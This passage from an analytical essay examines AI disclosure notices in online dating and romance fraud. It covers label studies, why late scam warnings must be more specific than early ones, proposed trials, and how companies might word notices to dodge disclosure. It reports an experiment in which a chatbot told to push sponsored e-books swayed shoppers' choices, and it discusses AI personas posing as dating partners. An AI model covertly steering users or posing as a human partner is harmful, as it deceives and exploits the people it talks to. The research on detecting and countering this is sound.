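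Disclosure doesn't always change how people judge what they read. According to *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), Li and Yang found in 2024 that an AI label made no significant difference to how accurate or credible people thought content was, whether a person or an AI had written it. That finding may not apply to dating profiles, because it concerned misinformation and other public content, which readers can judge without caring about the author, while a dating profile describes its author.

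This gives ordinary daters (Case D) an incentive to hide their use of AI, and few will volunteer it. A man who admits that a chatbot polished his messages can expect to lose some trust, but he usually loses none if he keeps quiet, because people are bad at spotting AI text. They rely on poor clues, such as wordy phrasing and grammatical errors, so they also suspect some people who wrote every word themselves.

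Most experiments also assign participants a partner. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports what happened when participants could choose whom to seek comfort from. This suggests that an early notice on a dating app would work mainly by leading people to choose other profiles, which experiments with compulsory chats can't detect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge this limitation in their own research.

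### First contact or the moment of payment

Gressel and colleagues note that scam victims often recognise the warning signs only after somebody reveals the deception. This is partly because they would lose so much by believing a warning. But a perfectly level-headed person would also respond less to a late warning than to an early one.

Suppose a warning is ten times as likely to appear when a match is a fraudster as when he is honest. A woman who puts the chance of fraud at 20 per cent on the first day should raise it to about 71 per cent when she sees the warning. After six weeks and hundreds of kind messages, she may put the chance at 1 per cent. Her reasoning is sound, but nearly all her evidence came from the fraudster. The same warning should now raise her estimate only to about 9 per cent. To bring it back to 71 per cent, she would need evidence about 250 times as likely to appear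 if he is a fraudster as if he is honest.

A late warning therefore has to be much more specific than an early one. "Three people have reported this account for fraud" might work where "Beware of romance scams" won't.

Telling people exactly what a chatbot promoted can change some of their minds, even if they were warned beforehand. In a shopping experiment, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book, most of them with a chatbot's help. When the researchers told the chatbot to push certain sponsored titles, 61.2 per cent of shoppers picked one. A warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label beside each title reduced this to 55.5 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. After choosing, shoppers could keep the book or take a dollar instead, and roughly a third kept it. The researchers then revealed which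 titles they had promoted and offered the dollar again. About one in seven of those who had kept a book now took the dollar, and the rate was about the same whether or not they had read the warning.

Choosing a free e-book carries much lower stakes than risking a life's savings, and most people kept their choice. Still, an early, general notice did not replace a later, specific one.

In fraud, a notice at first contact and a warning at payment also protect against different losses. The notice can prevent weeks of attachment, but only where software is doing the chatting. The payment warning also reaches the compound worker's target (Case A), and it concerns far fewer people. If a group courts 1,000 targets and ten reach the point of paying, a bank that could identify those ten could telephone each of them, though staff have sometimes failed to talk victims out of paying. The payment warning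 probably does more to protect savings. The customer in Case C may buy his first credits within an hour of joining, so a notice beside the purchase button would serve as both.

Researchers could test this by extending the WhatsApp trial. They could tell one group on the first day that a partner is an AI, tell another just before the request to install the app, and tell a third only afterwards. To detect a halving of the original 46 per cent installation rate, they would need about 65 people in each group, roughly nine times as many in total as finished the first trial. The trial would still test whether people install an app, not whether they send money, but it would measure the effect of disclosure on people who have spent days growing fond of the AI.

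### Notices that people read past

People can notice a label without using it. Nearly 98 per cent of the British participants who saw only the AI label remembered it afterwards, but it made no difference to them. The e-book shoppers scored only 35 per cent when tested on whether they could identify the promoted titles, even though those titles were labelled. Salvi and colleagues suspect that many shoppers saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice.

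Memory is unreliable in the other direction too, as almost 30 per cent of the British participants who had seen no label remembered one. A dating company accused of hiding its bots could probably find customers who sincerely recall a notice that never appeared, so an investigator should ask for the screens customers saw rather than rely on what they remember.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect of even their stronger notice may fade with repetition. Each of their participants saw it once. Someone living under the EU's rules may see harmless AI notices from a shop, an airline and a bank in one morning, and may have learned to skip them by the time one appears under a lover's photograph. A notice that interrupts the chat and requires an answer would be harder to skip, at least until it also became routine.

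A company that doesn't want to disclose AI clearly can also choose ambiguous wording. "AI-generated" on a dating profile could refer to the picture or the biography, and "AI-enhanced member" sounds like a paid upgrade. The company can also comply and then undo the effect, much as human-sounding speech worked against disclosure with the truck drivers. For example, if a persona opened with "Guilty, I'm a robot! So how was your day?", many people would take it as flirting.
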